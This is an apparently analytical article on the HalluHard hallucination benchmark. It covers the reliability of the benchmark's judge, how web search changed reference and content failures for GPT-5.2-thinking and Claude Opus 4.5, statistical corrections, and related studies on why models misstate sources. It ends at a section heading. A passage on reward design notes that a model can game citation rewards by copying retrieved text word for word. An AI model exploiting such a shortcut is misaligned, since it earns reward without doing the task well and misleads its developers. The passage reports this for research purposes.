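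Rejection rates that high are realistic, since nine of the 15 configurations without search had hallucination rates above 88% on the research questions. If a model like that had written the ten answers, a judge that rejected every claim without reading it would have agreed with the humans about as often as HalluHard's judge did. The humans accepted some claims in the published examples, so the real case is surely less extreme, but the paper does not name the models that wrote the ten answers.

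Kappa falls sharply when nearly all claims belong in one category, even if the judge makes few mistakes. It would be more informative to report how often the judge rejects claims that humans accept and how often it accepts claims that humans reject. Equal numbers of these errors would cancel out, making the overall hallucination rate correct even if many individual verdicts were wrong. If instead all 12 content disagreements in the research sample were wrongful rejections, the judge's hallucination rate there would be 12 points too high. Fan and colleagues do not report how many disagreements were of each kind.

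### Too strict and too lenient

Their examples at least show that the judge errs in both directions. It rejected the claim citing Carol Dweck's book for guiding questions about physics, which the humans accepted, and accepted the claim drawing a general rule about puns from the *Zatarain's* opinion, which the human reviewer rejected.

The judge made both mistakes on answers that extended an idea from a source. It treated the extension as an addition in the first case and as part of the source in the second, under similar rules that forbid inference. A judge that was always too strict would be less of a problem, because the hallucination rates would all be too high and comparisons between models would mostly still hold. A judge whose standard varies from claim to claim adds noise, and possibly bias if one model's style of paraphrase triggers more rejections than another's.

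Fan and colleagues reply that people have the same trouble. Most of the students' disagreements about content arose because one wanted the claim's specific terms to appear in the source, while the other was satisfied if the source clearly supported the idea. This is a fair defence of using the judge in place of a human checker, but a weaker defence of the measurement. If two careful people disagree about what counts as support, the hallucination rate partly depends on whose standard the judge happens to follow. The students' 92.5% agreement roughly limits how precise any such rate can be.

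### References that exist but fail

The judge's errors on references tend to be wrongful rejections. Fan and colleagues describe it as more conservative than people when a citation is ambiguous or has a small mistake. In their example, the judge rejected the article by Heller and Hollabaugh over one digit in the page range. Under the dependency rule, the claim then failed the content check too.

The students had difficulties here too, sometimes because one checked a detail that the other overlooked. More often, the citation gave only an author and a year, and one student picked a plausible paper while the other decided that the paper did not address the topic. They still agreed that the content of these claims was unsupported, which suggests that the dependency rule does little harm when a citation is vague. It does more harm in a case like Heller and Hollabaugh, where everyone can tell which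 article is meant.

In law, wrong reference verdicts usually came from failed searches. One answer cited *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a 2003 decision of a federal appeals court, as "339 F.3d 388", meaning page 388 of volume 339 of the published reports, where the decision begins. The judge found the opinion under its docket number on FindLaw, a free legal website, but rejected the reference because it could not confirm the volume and page from the records it had found. The human reviewer confirmed that the citation was correct, including the two pages the answer had pointed to.

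The instructions require this result, because they tell the judge to count any detail it cannot verify as wrong. The rule has some appeal for a lawyer who needs a citation that others can check. But a person could confirm *Chapa* easily enough, and the judge failed to because of the limits of a few Google searches. The problem is likely to be worse for models without search, since a model that has just found a document online will tend to cite something the judge can find online too.

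The judge disagreed with the humans on only about three in 100 references in research and six in 100 in law, so its reference verdicts are fairly trustworthy overall. But a few false alarms matter more when real failures are rare. If 5% of references were wrong, and the judge rejected all of those plus 3% of the good ones, the measured failure rate would be nearly 8%.

### The 1,500-word limit

The selection of passages is probably the weakest point. The judge can accept a claim after finding one passage that supports it, but to reject a claim as unsupported, it has to conclude that no such passage exists, usually after reading only a small part of the source. A research paper often has 8,000 words or more, and the limit of 1,500 applies to all the retrieved documents together.

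Wrongful rejection is a particular risk when a claim combines a result from one part of a paper with a condition from another, because the selected text has to include both. It is also a risk when a claim describes a method in ordinary words but the paper uses technical terms or a formula, because the right block may get a low similarity score. An overstated claim could also pass if the selected text states a finding but omits a later section that limits the finding to a few patients.

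The fallback helps only if the judge detects that something is missing. That would be obvious if a block were on the wrong topic, but an embedding search tends to return blocks that are on the right topic and lack the one relevant detail, which is harder to detect.

Fan and colleagues do not test the limit separately. Their comparison with SAFE shows that 1,500 words from full documents are better than snippets, but not how much better the complete documents would be. Any errors the limit caused are already counted in the overall agreement with the students, so on those ten answers they cannot exceed the 12 content disagreements. The limit could cause more errors with longer documents, such as clinical guidelines.

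Repeated runs would not reveal the problem either. Fan and colleagues tested the model GLM-4.7 at three settings of "temperature", which controls how random the choice of words is. Each setting required new answers and new verdicts, yet the average rates were 77.1%, 77.2% and 77.5%. Rates within a single field varied more; in law, they ranged from 64.6% to 69.4%. The close averages suggest that random errors largely even out over thousands of claims, but an error that the judge makes every time, such as missing what the selection leaves out, would remain in all three.

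Fan and colleagues provide scripts for the claim-based judging, so another team could measure the effect of the word limit by raising it, running the same claims again and counting how many rejections turn into passes.

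## How much did web search reduce each kind of failure?

Fan and colleagues published separate rates for the two kinds of failure only for the research questions, and only for the two models they tested both with and without search. Each rate is a share of the claims the judge checked.

| Model | Web search | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | no | 28.1% | 73.8% |
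| GPT-5.2-thinking | yes | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, only about one claim in 15 had a reference failure. Content failures also fell but remained far more common, affecting about half of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims and three in ten of Claude Opus 4.5's.

Fan and colleagues conclude that search markedly reduces reference failures, but that getting models to write what their sources support remains difficult. The Decoder put it more strongly, saying that search "primarily reduces reference errors" and that Claude Opus 4.5's content errors "fell much less". The model's content errors fell by more percentage points than its reference errors (54.4 against 31.6), but by a somewhat smaller proportion (65% against 82%).

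Neither comparison is a fair test, because the two columns count many of the same claims.

### Separating the failures

Claude Opus 4.5's reference and content failure rates without search add up to 122.5%, so some claims must count toward both. This overlap occurs because the judge also records a content failure for nearly every reference failure. Search could therefore lower the content failure rate just by reducing reference failures, even if the models described real sources no more accurately than before.

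The overlap disappears if reference failures are subtracted from all failures. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check, so:

content-only failures = hallucination rate − reference failure rate

For GPT-5.2-thinking without search, the result is 75.3% − 28.1% = 47.2%.

| Model | Web search | Hallucination rate | Reference failures | Content-only failures | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
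| GPT-5.2-thinking | no | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | yes | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

The last two columns are calculations from the paper's tables, not results that Fan and colleagues report. They assume that the hallucination rates and reference failure rates, which appear in separate tables, describe the same claims. That seems likely because the content failure rates almost match the hallucination rates. Subtracting reference failures from the content failure rates instead would give nearly the same results: 45.7% and 45.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking, and 45.3% and 22.5% for Claude Opus 4.5.

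### Did search mainly fix the citations?

GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucination rate fell by 22.7 points with search. A drop in reference failures accounts for 21.7 of those points and a drop in content-only failures for the other 1.0, so search mainly fixed this model's citations.

With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate fell by 54.4 points. Fewer reference failures accounted for 31.6 points, more than half of the improvement. The other 22.8 points came from fewer content-only failures, a drop as large as GPT-5.2-thinking's entire improvement.

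Without search, the two models had similar rates of content-only failures: 47.2% of claims for GPT-5.2-thinking and 45.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. The contrast between them appeared only when they could search.

Two models are too few to show which is typical. Fan and colleagues state that content failures far outnumber reference failures across all their models and fields, but they give no other figures that would allow the same subtraction. The legal and medical results therefore cannot be split by kind of failure.

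### Claims with a correct citation

A reader who has already confirmed that a cited paper exists will want to know how likely it is to support the claim. That calls for a different denominator, which leaves out the claims with bad references:

failure rate among correctly cited claims = content-only failures / (100% − reference failures)

With web search, the share of real citations that didn't support the claim fell from 65.6% (47.2 / 71.9) to 49.4% (46.2 / 93.6) for GPT-5.2-thinking, and from 73.9% (45.4 / 61.4) to 24.3% (22.6 / 93.0) for Claude Opus 4.5. So on research questions as hard as these, about half of GPT-5.2-thinking's real citations supported the claim when it used search, compared with about three in four of Claude Opus 4.5's.

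GPT-5.2-thinking's rate fell by 16 points even though its content-only failures barely changed as a share of all claims. Without search, about 72 of every 100 claims had a correct citation, of which 47 were unsupported and 25 supported. With search, about 94 had a correct citation, of which 46 were unsupported and 47 supported (the figures don't quite add up because of rounding). The number of correct citations grew by 22, and the number of supported claims grew by about as much.

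Correcting references alone would have reduced hallucinations much less than search did, which complicates the verdict on "mainly". If search had only corrected GPT-5.2-thinking's references, and the newly correct citations had failed the content check as often as its other correct citations (65.6%), content-only failures would have risen from 47.2% to 61.4% of all claims. Many claims that had failed on the reference would have failed on the content instead. The hallucination rate would have fallen only to 67.8%, a drop of 7.5 points instead of 22.7. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a drop of 8.2 points instead of 54.4.

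The gain can't be divided uniquely between better references and better support, because a claim passes only if its reference is correct and its content is supported. Each improvement therefore adds more when it is counted second. Counting references second attributes 11.0 points to them with GPT-5.2-thinking and 23.9 with Claude Opus 4.5, which is still less than half of the gain in both cases.

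So the phrase is accurate for GPT-5.2-thinking if it means that most of the failures search removed were reference failures, but it is probably wrong for both models if it means that search did not make them better at describing real sources.

A newer and much narrower experiment also points to better support among real citations. In *MagTrace*, Sun and Peng (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 about the magnetic order of 18 materials (the pattern in which a material's magnetic moments point). The model answered from memory, from the abstracts returned by one literature search, and as an agent that could search four literature databases repeatedly and read parts of papers. From memory, it cited titles that led to no indexed paper for 25% of the magnetic orders that could be checked. When a cited paper existed and had an abstract, the abstract contradicted the claim for 17% of the citations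 from memory and 7% of the agent's.

Those percentages are much lower than HalluHard's partly because they count only contradictions. Papers that don't address the claim fall into a separate category, and the judge in this study read only abstracts. The agent also had more help than an ordinary search tool gives. For each material, it could read extracts of up to 8,000 characters from as many as 20 papers, and if the agent cited a paper it had never retrieved, a program sent the answer back once. The result shows that access to the literature can improve the use of real sources, but not that a standard search tool will do so.

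### Different answers, different claims

HalluHard compares answers written with search to answers written without it, and the two sets need not contain the same claims. We therefore can't conclude that search fixed 22 of GPT-5.2-thinking's bad references and left the same 46 or so misdescribed sources unchanged.

A model without search has to cite from memory. If asked how survival analysis handles incomplete data, it might make a general statement and cite a famous textbook. With search, it might find a paper on one method and report the conditions under which that method works. The second answer has a better reference and more detail, but the source has to support each detail.

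A different first answer also leads to different follow-up questions, so by the third turn the two runs may be about quite different things.

Search could therefore have eliminated many of GPT-5.2-thinking's content-only failures and introduced a similar number of new ones. The published rates show only the net change. A test that gave the model the same claims twice, once with the source text and once without, could separate these effects, but it would no longer test claims that models generate themselves.

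Some evidence suggests that search also changes the style of answers. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared the wording of GPT's answers without search with that of two search systems, GPT with search and Google's AI answers. Words expressing certainty and words expressing doubt were both rarer with search, but words expressing doubt fell more, so the ratio of certain to tentative language rose from 0.39 to 0.49.

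Under HalluHard's rules, a paraphrase fails if it is more certain than its source. If models drop words like "may" or "suggests" when they search, that alone would increase content failures and hide some of the benefit of having the source's text. The questions in *Answer Bubbles* included everyday subjects such as technology and travel, so this shift toward certainty may be smaller in answers about scientific papers.

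### Sampling error

Each research run involved at most 1,500 claims from 100 conversations. GPT-5.2-thinking's content-only failures changed by 1.0 point, and the margin of error on that change would be about 3.6 points if the claims were independent. Even on this generous assumption, the true change could be zero, a modest fall or a small rise.

The claims are not independent. Up to 15 come from the same conversation, where they may concern the same paper or repeat the same misunderstanding. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a standard approximation for how much such grouping increases the variance of an average:

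design effect = 1 + ρ(*B* − 1)

*B* is the number of observations in each group, here 15. ρ (rho) is the share of the variation that lies between groups. Grouping makes no difference if ρ is 0. If ρ is 1, every claim in a conversation gets the same verdict, so 1,500 claims contain no more information than 100. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, so a ρ of 0.2 would give a design effect of 3.8 and nearly double the margin.

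Fan and colleagues do not report ρ, but *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a small study of AI tools answering questions about a set of documents, suggests that ρ isn't negligible. Only 12 of 40 responses contained any hallucination, but those that did averaged four for Google's Gemini, three for Google's NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for three other benchmarks with and without an adjustment for grouped questions. The adjustment increased the standard errors by 10% on one benchmark and 88% on another, and roughly tripled them on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage. DROP's groups are the closest in size to HalluHard's conversations, so tripling the margins of error seems a reasonable pessimistic assumption.

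| Change with search | Measured fall | Margin if claims were independent | Margin if tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, reference failures | 21.7 points | ±2.6 | ±8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, content-only failures | 1.0 point | ±3.6 | ±11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, content-only failures | 22.8 points | ±3.3 | ±10 |

These margins assume the full 1,500 claims in every run and would be a little wider with fewer. Even so, GPT-5.2-thinking's references clearly improved, and Claude Opus 4.5's content-only failures clearly fell. The two models' changes in content-only failures differed by 21.8 points, which is more than the margin even if it is tripled to about 15 points.

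GPT-5.2-thinking's own content-only result is much less certain. The data are consistent with no change, but also with a fall of ten points. A one-point change can easily arise. When Fan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 without search a second time, changing only the temperature setting, its hallucination rate on research questions was 82.2% instead of 84.0%.

These margins could be narrower. When two runs answer the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question, because some questions are hard in both runs and that shared difficulty cancels out. Anyone with HalluHard's results for each conversation could do this, at least for conversations that began with the same seed question.

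### Judge error

Larger samples would not remove the judge's mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct a measured rate for them, using a formula from 1978 that Rogan and Gladen developed for imperfect tests. Written for failures instead of correct answers, it is:

*f* = (*p* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

Here *p* is the failure rate the judge reports and *f* is the corrected rate. *a* is the share of good claims the judge wrongly rejects, and *b* is the share of bad claims it wrongly accepts.

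The judge disagreed with the human checkers on content for roughly 12% of research claims. Those disagreements could be any mix of the two errors, so the simplest assumption is that *a* and *b* are both 12%. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate among correctly cited claims with search then becomes (24.3 − 12) / 76, or about 16%. GPT-5.2-thinking's goes from 49.4% to 49.2%.

The effect of the same error rate depends on how many claims really fail. If 16 of every 100 correctly cited claims really fail, the judge catches about 14 of them but also rejects about 10 of the 84 good ones, for a reported total of 24. When half the claims fail, the wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances almost cancel out.

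A judge that erred mostly in one direction would have a different effect. The table compares a judge with equal error rates, a strict judge that wrongly rejects 20% of good claims and accepts 4% of bad ones, and a lenient judge with those rates reversed.

| Failure rate among correctly cited claims | As measured | Equal errors | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 65.6% | 71% | 60% | 81% |
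| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 49.4% | 49% | 39% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 73.9% | 81% | 71% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 24.3% | 16% | 6% | 27% |

Claude Opus 4.5's true rate with search could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 27%, but the comparisons are more reliable. In every column, search helps both models more than the measured rates suggest, and Claude Opus 4.5 with search does far better than GPT-5.2-thinking with search. Correcting for a judge's random errors makes the differences larger because those errors make good and bad answers look more alike.

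The 12% is a rough figure, based on only ten answers. In one example with a somewhat worse judge, Lee and colleagues calculate that narrowing the corrected rate to a ten-point range would take about 200 human-checked items, even with unlimited claims to judge. The 12% also covers claims with bad references, whose content verdicts are usually automatic and often easy. If those claims caused few of the disagreements, the judge's error rate on correctly cited claims would be higher than 12%. With a 15% error rate in each direction, Claude Opus 4.5's 24.3% would fall to about 13% after correction.

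Reference verdicts need a smaller correction, because the judge disagreed with people on only about 3% of them. Assuming 3% errors in each direction, the correction would lower the reference failure rates with search from 6.4% to 3.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 7.0% to 4.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. It would hardly change the rates without search. Some of the remaining failures will be real papers cited with a wrong detail. However, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models with web search still cite some sources that do not exist.

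All of these corrections assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in every run. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when a judge's error rates differ between models, correcting both models with a single rate can make the better one look worse. In one of Fiedler's tests, two judges graded biology answers from two small models, and both judges were much better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for the other.

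HalluHard's judge could easily have been harsher on answers written without search. A model that has just read a web page tends to reuse its wording, which makes the supporting passage easier for the judge to find. A model writing from memory may word the same point differently, and the judge, which receives only about 1,500 words of retrieved text, may miss the match. Search would then appear to improve support more than it actually did.

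Judge error is unlikely to explain all of the difference between Claude Opus 4.5's measured rates with and without search. Suppose search made no difference to how often correctly cited claims were supported, and the judge made no mistakes on answers written with search. To produce the measured rates, the judge would have had to wrongly reject about 66% of the correctly cited, supported claims written without search. It would then have been wrong on half of all correctly cited claims in that run, which is hard to reconcile with the 12% disagreement in the human check.

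For GPT-5.2-thinking, the judge would have had to wrongly reject only about 32% of the good claims. That would make it wrong about 16% of the correctly cited claims, which isn't far above 12%. Such a lopsided pattern is unlikely, but a milder version could explain a good part of the apparent fall from 65.6% to 49.4%. Human checks of perhaps a few hundred claims from each of the four runs would show how much of the fall it explains.

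## Why do models misstate sources that they have found?

On HalluHard's research questions, both models with search mostly cited real sources but often made claims that those sources didn't support. A claim can become unsupported at several points between the search query and the finished sentence. Suppose a user asks how survival analysis deals with people who leave a study early, and the model finds a real paper comparing two methods. It cites the paper for the claim that one method stays accurate when 40% of participants drop out, but the limit given in the paper is 20%.

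The search result may have shown only a title and a snippet, without the limit. The model may have followed the link but reached only the abstract, or received the full text and overlooked the table that gives the limit. Without the correct figure, it may have filled in a plausible one from similar papers in its training text. Or it may have written the sentence first and then cited whichever search result seemed to fit.

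HalluHard's judge receives only the finished answer, so it records the same content-only failure whatever the cause. Most of the evidence about why models misstate sources comes from other experiments.

### The explanations in the HalluHard paper

Fan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the content failures but did not test any of them by experiment. One is that the models could not open PDFs linked in their search results. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, so a model might have had only a snippet or an abstract, while the judge could download the PDF and search its text.

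This fits GPT-5.2-thinking, whose hallucination rate with search was 52.6% on research questions and 35.6% on legal ones. It fits Claude Opus 4.5 less well, because its rate was slightly lower on research (29.6%) than on law (33.0%). The two fields differ in many other ways, so these comparisons are only weak evidence.

Another suggestion is that paper titles are repeated all over the web, while the details of a paper usually appear only in its full text. A model would therefore see a well-known title many times in training and a particular result perhaps once. Fan and colleagues see a parallel in the coding questions, where models invented functions more often than whole packages. The explanation is plausible for answers written from memory, but it explains less about answers written with search, where the model may be able to open the full text. It applies there only if the model doesn't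 read the text and relies on memory instead.

The researchers also noticed that Claude cited many more encyclopedic sources than GPT, which more often retrieved research papers. They think this probably explains why the two models' content failure rates differ. An encyclopedia article is usually an ordinary web page that makes general points in plain language, so a general claim is easy to match to it. A model could lower its content failure rate by choosing such sources without reading any source more carefully.

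The paper does not report how often each model cited each kind of source, but a rough calculation shows how much their sources would have to differ to explain the whole gap in failure rates. Suppose both models misdescribed 10% of the encyclopedia articles they cited and 60% of the research papers. Claude would then have to cite encyclopedias for about 71% of its correctly cited claims to produce its 24.3% failure rate on those claims, and GPT for about 21% to produce its 49.4% rate. That is possible, but a smaller difference in sources would leave part of the gap unexplained. Giving both models the same documents would show how much of the gap comes from how accurately they read.

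### Seeing only the start of a source

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested whether models support their claims better when they see more of each source. The experiment used one small model, Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters and runs on a laptop. The model wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions, each taken from the title and abstract of a 2025 paper, using a fixed collection of 1,062 documents. Chaganti varied how many characters of each source the model saw while writing.

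When the model was given 400 characters per source, about the length of a long search snippet, the cited source supported 44.6% of its claims. This rose to 55.4% with 800 characters and 58.1% with 1,500. The average number of cited claims per brief also rose, from 19.2 to 20.7, so the improvement did not come from making fewer claims. Each brief had roughly 12 supported claims instead of 8.6. A second automated judge found a similar improvement, from 43.8% to 60.7%, although neither judge was checked against human judgments on these documents.

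Chaganti also replaced the search results with the papers that the original authors had cited and ran the test again. Support rose from 36.7% at 400 characters to 58.0% at 1,500, almost the same as with ordinary search results. Better search helped the model cite the right papers but not describe them more accurately.

This is the clearest evidence that short extracts cause content failures and that longer ones reduce them. But 1,500 characters is only about 250 words, roughly the length of an abstract. Most of the benefit of going from a snippet to an abstract came from the first 400 extra characters, and the experiment does not show what a model would gain from a whole paper. Chaganti notes that WebCiteS, an earlier study of Chinese search results, found that citations got worse when models received full pages instead of selected snippets.

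### Losing the right passage among many

A model that has the right text may still fail to use it. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results, with 254 questions in the larger of its two main sets. It measures whether answers are correct but does not check citations, so its results bear on HalluHard only indirectly.

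Search made some models less accurate. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, fell from 22.4% to 11.0% when the researchers pasted Google results into its prompt. On questions whose answers never change, it fell from 32.9% to 15.2%, so the results often led the model to miss questions it could otherwise answer. GPT-5's accuracy, however, rose from 37.8% without search to 63.8% with it.

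The search method may explain part of this contrast, because GPT-5 used ChatGPT's built-in search. GPT-4.1 scored 15.0% without search, 14.6% with pasted results and 20.5% with the built-in tool. GPT-5's score may also be a little too high, because the questions were public before the test and it could have found the answers online.

In another version of the test, Pham and colleagues gave models one useful document among others that looked relevant but did not help. When the useful document came first, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 24.0% with 12 misleading documents to 3.9% with 30. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini, a newer model, fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%, so long, cluttered contexts may be becoming less of a problem. Even with the useful document alone, GPT-4.1 answered only 48.0% of the questions correctly and o3-mini 56.7%. Many of the questions require counting or comparing, so some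 of those errors come from faulty reasoning rather than misreading.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the citations in research reports written by two newer models. They varied the maximum number of tool calls (uses of a tool such as web search) each model could make. When the limit rose from 2 calls to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. At every limit, over 92% of the links worked and led to relevant pages.

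The researchers say the models spread their attention over too many passages and so mix up facts from different sources. The experiment does not separate this cause from others. For example, a model that searches more may also write a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The researchers do not give the number of citations behind each percentage, and the figures for the lowest limit may be based on very few (11 out of 14 would give 78.6%). Still, GPT-5.4's decline is too steep and consistent to dismiss.

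This result is compatible with Chaganti's, because Chaganti's model saw more of each source, while these models could consult more sources. Together, the two experiments suggest that a model should read fewer sources at greater length, though neither experiment tested that combination.

### Where research systems introduce errors

Some research systems divide the work among several agents, which are copies of a language model with different tasks. One agent searches, another takes notes and a third writes the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) used the records of three such systems to check each agent's sentences against the material that agent had received. The table gives the share of sentences or extracts with an error, which could be unsupported content or a missing or incomplete citation.

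| Stage | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts copied from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Summaries of search results | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapter drafts | none | 61.6% | none |
| Final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The agents did well when they handled one document at a time. AI-Q's search summaries, the only ones that combined all the documents found for a query, had far more errors than those of the other two systems. The choice of model may also affect error rates, since AI-Q and MS-Agent use weaker models for the early stages than for the final report. But TrajectoryKit uses the same small model throughout, and its error rate still rose from 14.9% for single documents to 50.0% for notes, which suggests that combining sources is difficult in itself.

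Hirsch and colleagues also traced the errors in the finished reports to their origin. In AI-Q, 84.7% began with the agent that wrote the final report. This figure probably understates the role of the notes, because the tracing works backward from the final report and stops at the first agent found to have made a mistake. It would miss a different fault in the notes that affected the same sentence.

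These results led the researchers to replace AI-Q's notes with extracts from the sources, so that the final writer worked from the sources' own words. On 50 questions, the share of supported statements (citation recall) rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of supporting citations (citation precision) rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The report quality score hardly changed, from 52.6 to 52.4, so the reports probably did not lose much content.

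The recall figures have standard errors of about 4 points each, so the 5-point gain could be due to chance. The gain in precision is somewhat more convincing. A stricter form of this remedy would make the model copy out a supporting passage before writing each claim. The experiment gave the writer suitable passages to start from but did not require this step.

### Filling gaps from memory

When a source doesn't supply a detail, a model can guess or decline to answer. Fan and colleagues studied this choice with 350 short questions in seven groups of 50. Two groups were about real but obscure items (artworks by lesser-known artists and papers with fewer than 50 citations), and two contained the same kinds of questions about invented artworks and papers. One question was about the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another was about which gallery represents "Fragments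 of the Lost Meridian", which does not exist. The other three groups covered history, geography and science and mixed extremely obscure facts with invented ones, so the comparison between obscure and invented items uses only the 200 questions in the first four groups.

Models declined to answer more often when an item was invented, and gave wrong answers more often when it was real but obscure. The researchers suggest that an invented title is absent from the training text, so a model can detect that it has no information about it. An obscure paper may be mentioned a few times, which gives the model enough information to make a guess that could be right. With thinking switched on, GPT-5.2 declined considerably more often, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

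This helps explain why models without search attach the wrong authors, years and journals to real papers. It explains little about answers written with search, because a search result supplies the details that the questions about papers ask for. Models may similarly guess at a paper's contents, because an abstract gives them the subject and method, which are enough for a good guess at the result. But the experiment did not test this. It also used short questions, and models declined to answer those far more often than they declined in HalluHard's long answers.

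The repeated references in HalluHard's conversations have even less to do with search, because the seven configurations for which Fan and colleagues counted repeats all ran without it. Across the seven, 137 of 1,860 wrong references from first answers reappeared later, or about 7% (3.7% to 20.5% for individual models). Some of these may not have been copied from the earlier answers, since a model that recalls a wrong reference once may recall it again.

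With search, this kind of repetition could explain very few failures. GPT-5.2-thinking had reference failures in 6.4% of its claims, which would be about 32 of the 500 claims judged from its first answers. Even if the model repeated a fifth of those references, that would affect only about seven of the 1,000 or so later claims. Models might also copy a wrong description of a real source from an earlier answer instead of reopening the page. That could matter much more for content failures, but the count covers only wrong references.

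The research systems provide more direct evidence that models invent claims after a search. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were statements not fully supported by the material given to the responsible agent. In TrajectoryKit, the figure was 95%. Hirsch and colleagues repeatedly found precise but invented statistics in TrajectoryKit's reports, attached to sources that did not contain them. The sources were available, but the method cannot show whether the numbers came from the model's memory or from a misreading.

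Hirsch and colleagues added one instruction to AI-Q's final writer, forbidding information without a supporting citation. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% and precision from 87.6% to 91.0%, with no change in report quality. These gains are about as uncertain as those from the extracts.

The instruction also seems to have mainly reduced missing citations. The final writer made fewer errors overall, and the share that were citation errors fell from 70% to 60%, while the share that were unsupported content rose from about 30% to 40%. The model may have become better at citing what it had read without becoming much less likely to invent content.

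### Adding the citation afterwards

A model can also write a sentence first and find a source for it later. Wallat and colleagues looked for signs of this in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. In its standard procedure, the model predicts which documents are relevant and which to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes the answer again with citations.

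The researchers had the model answer real search queries from the Natural Questions dataset using Wikipedia passages. They took a short phrase, typically two to four tokens (words or parts of words), that the model had given a citation, and added it to the end of a different document. For example, they might add "Emperor penguin" to a passage that did not otherwise support the answer. Then they asked the question again and checked whether the model cited the altered document for that phrase.

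When the altered document was random, the model cited it in 116 of 936 cases, or 12%. The rate was 57% for documents the model had considered relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These rates include only cases where the new answer repeated the phrase, which happened 63% to 70% of the time.

The model therefore seems to choose some of its citations by matching words, which can easily produce a content failure. For example, a model that does this might cite a page about Berlin's nightlife to support the claim that Berlin is the capital of Germany, because "Berlin" appears on the page.

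However, the abstract's statement that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful goes too far. The 57% comes from the type of planted document most likely to mislead the model, and ordinary documents rarely end with a stray phrase from the answer. The experiment also covered only very short phrases and one model, which is now more than two years old. HalluHard's claims are usually whole sentences, for which word matching is harder. It is also not known at what point Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2-thinking chose their sources.

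Developers can try to train models not to misstate sources by rewarding citations that support their claims. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, each answer is scored, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. Most of the training score came from a list of criteria for a good answer, with extra rewards for format, searching and citations that support the claims. On a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, the model's score rose from 72.3 to 88.3. The benchmark scores content as well as citations, so the 16-point rise does not measure the effect of the citation reward alone.

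Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, used a similar mixture and gave the exact weights:

reward = 0.5 × content + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

A report could in principle earn 80% of this reward with worthless citations. Giving citations a larger weight would push the model harder towards supported claims, but it would also encourage shortcuts. Shao and colleagues mention that a model can raise its citation precision by copying retrieved text word for word, and their system generates criteria that penalise this during training. HalluHard would count a copied sentence as fully supported even if it did little to answer the question.

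### Revising the answer after a check

Another approach is to correct the model's mistakes before the user sees the answer. Chaganti tried this with the same small model in a separate set of shorter briefs. An automated checker looked for weak claims, and the system removed them, rewrote them or gave them a different citation. A different automated judge scored the results, so the checker did not score its own work.

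| Version | Supported claims | Expected papers cited | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 43.7% | 38.5% | 0.168 |
| Weak claims removed | 68.9% | 26.7% | 0.184 |
| Weak claims rewritten | 65.9% | 29.9% | 0.197 |
| Weak claims given new citations | 67.2% | 27.5% | 0.185 |

The expected papers are those that the original paper cited on the subject. For each brief, Chaganti calculates a combined score by multiplying the share of supported claims by the share of expected papers cited, and then averages the scores.

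The revisions raised the share of supported claims by 22 to 25 points, more than any other change for which support was measured separately. Much of this gain came from citing less. For example, if a draft has 100 claims and 44 are supported, deleting 36 of the unsupported ones raises the rate to 69% without adding any supported claims. The revised briefs also lost useful citations, citing 22% to 31% fewer of the expected papers.

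Removing an unsupported claim still helps a reader who would otherwise have believed it. But revision raised the combined score only from 0.168 to between 0.184 and 0.197, and Chaganti concludes that it does not really beat the first draft on this measure. In the main experiment, showing the model 1,500 characters of each search result instead of 400 raised the same score from 0.179 to 0.222. The share of expected papers cited stayed at about 40%, so nearly all of that gain came from better support.

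## Do other studies find real citations with unsupported content?

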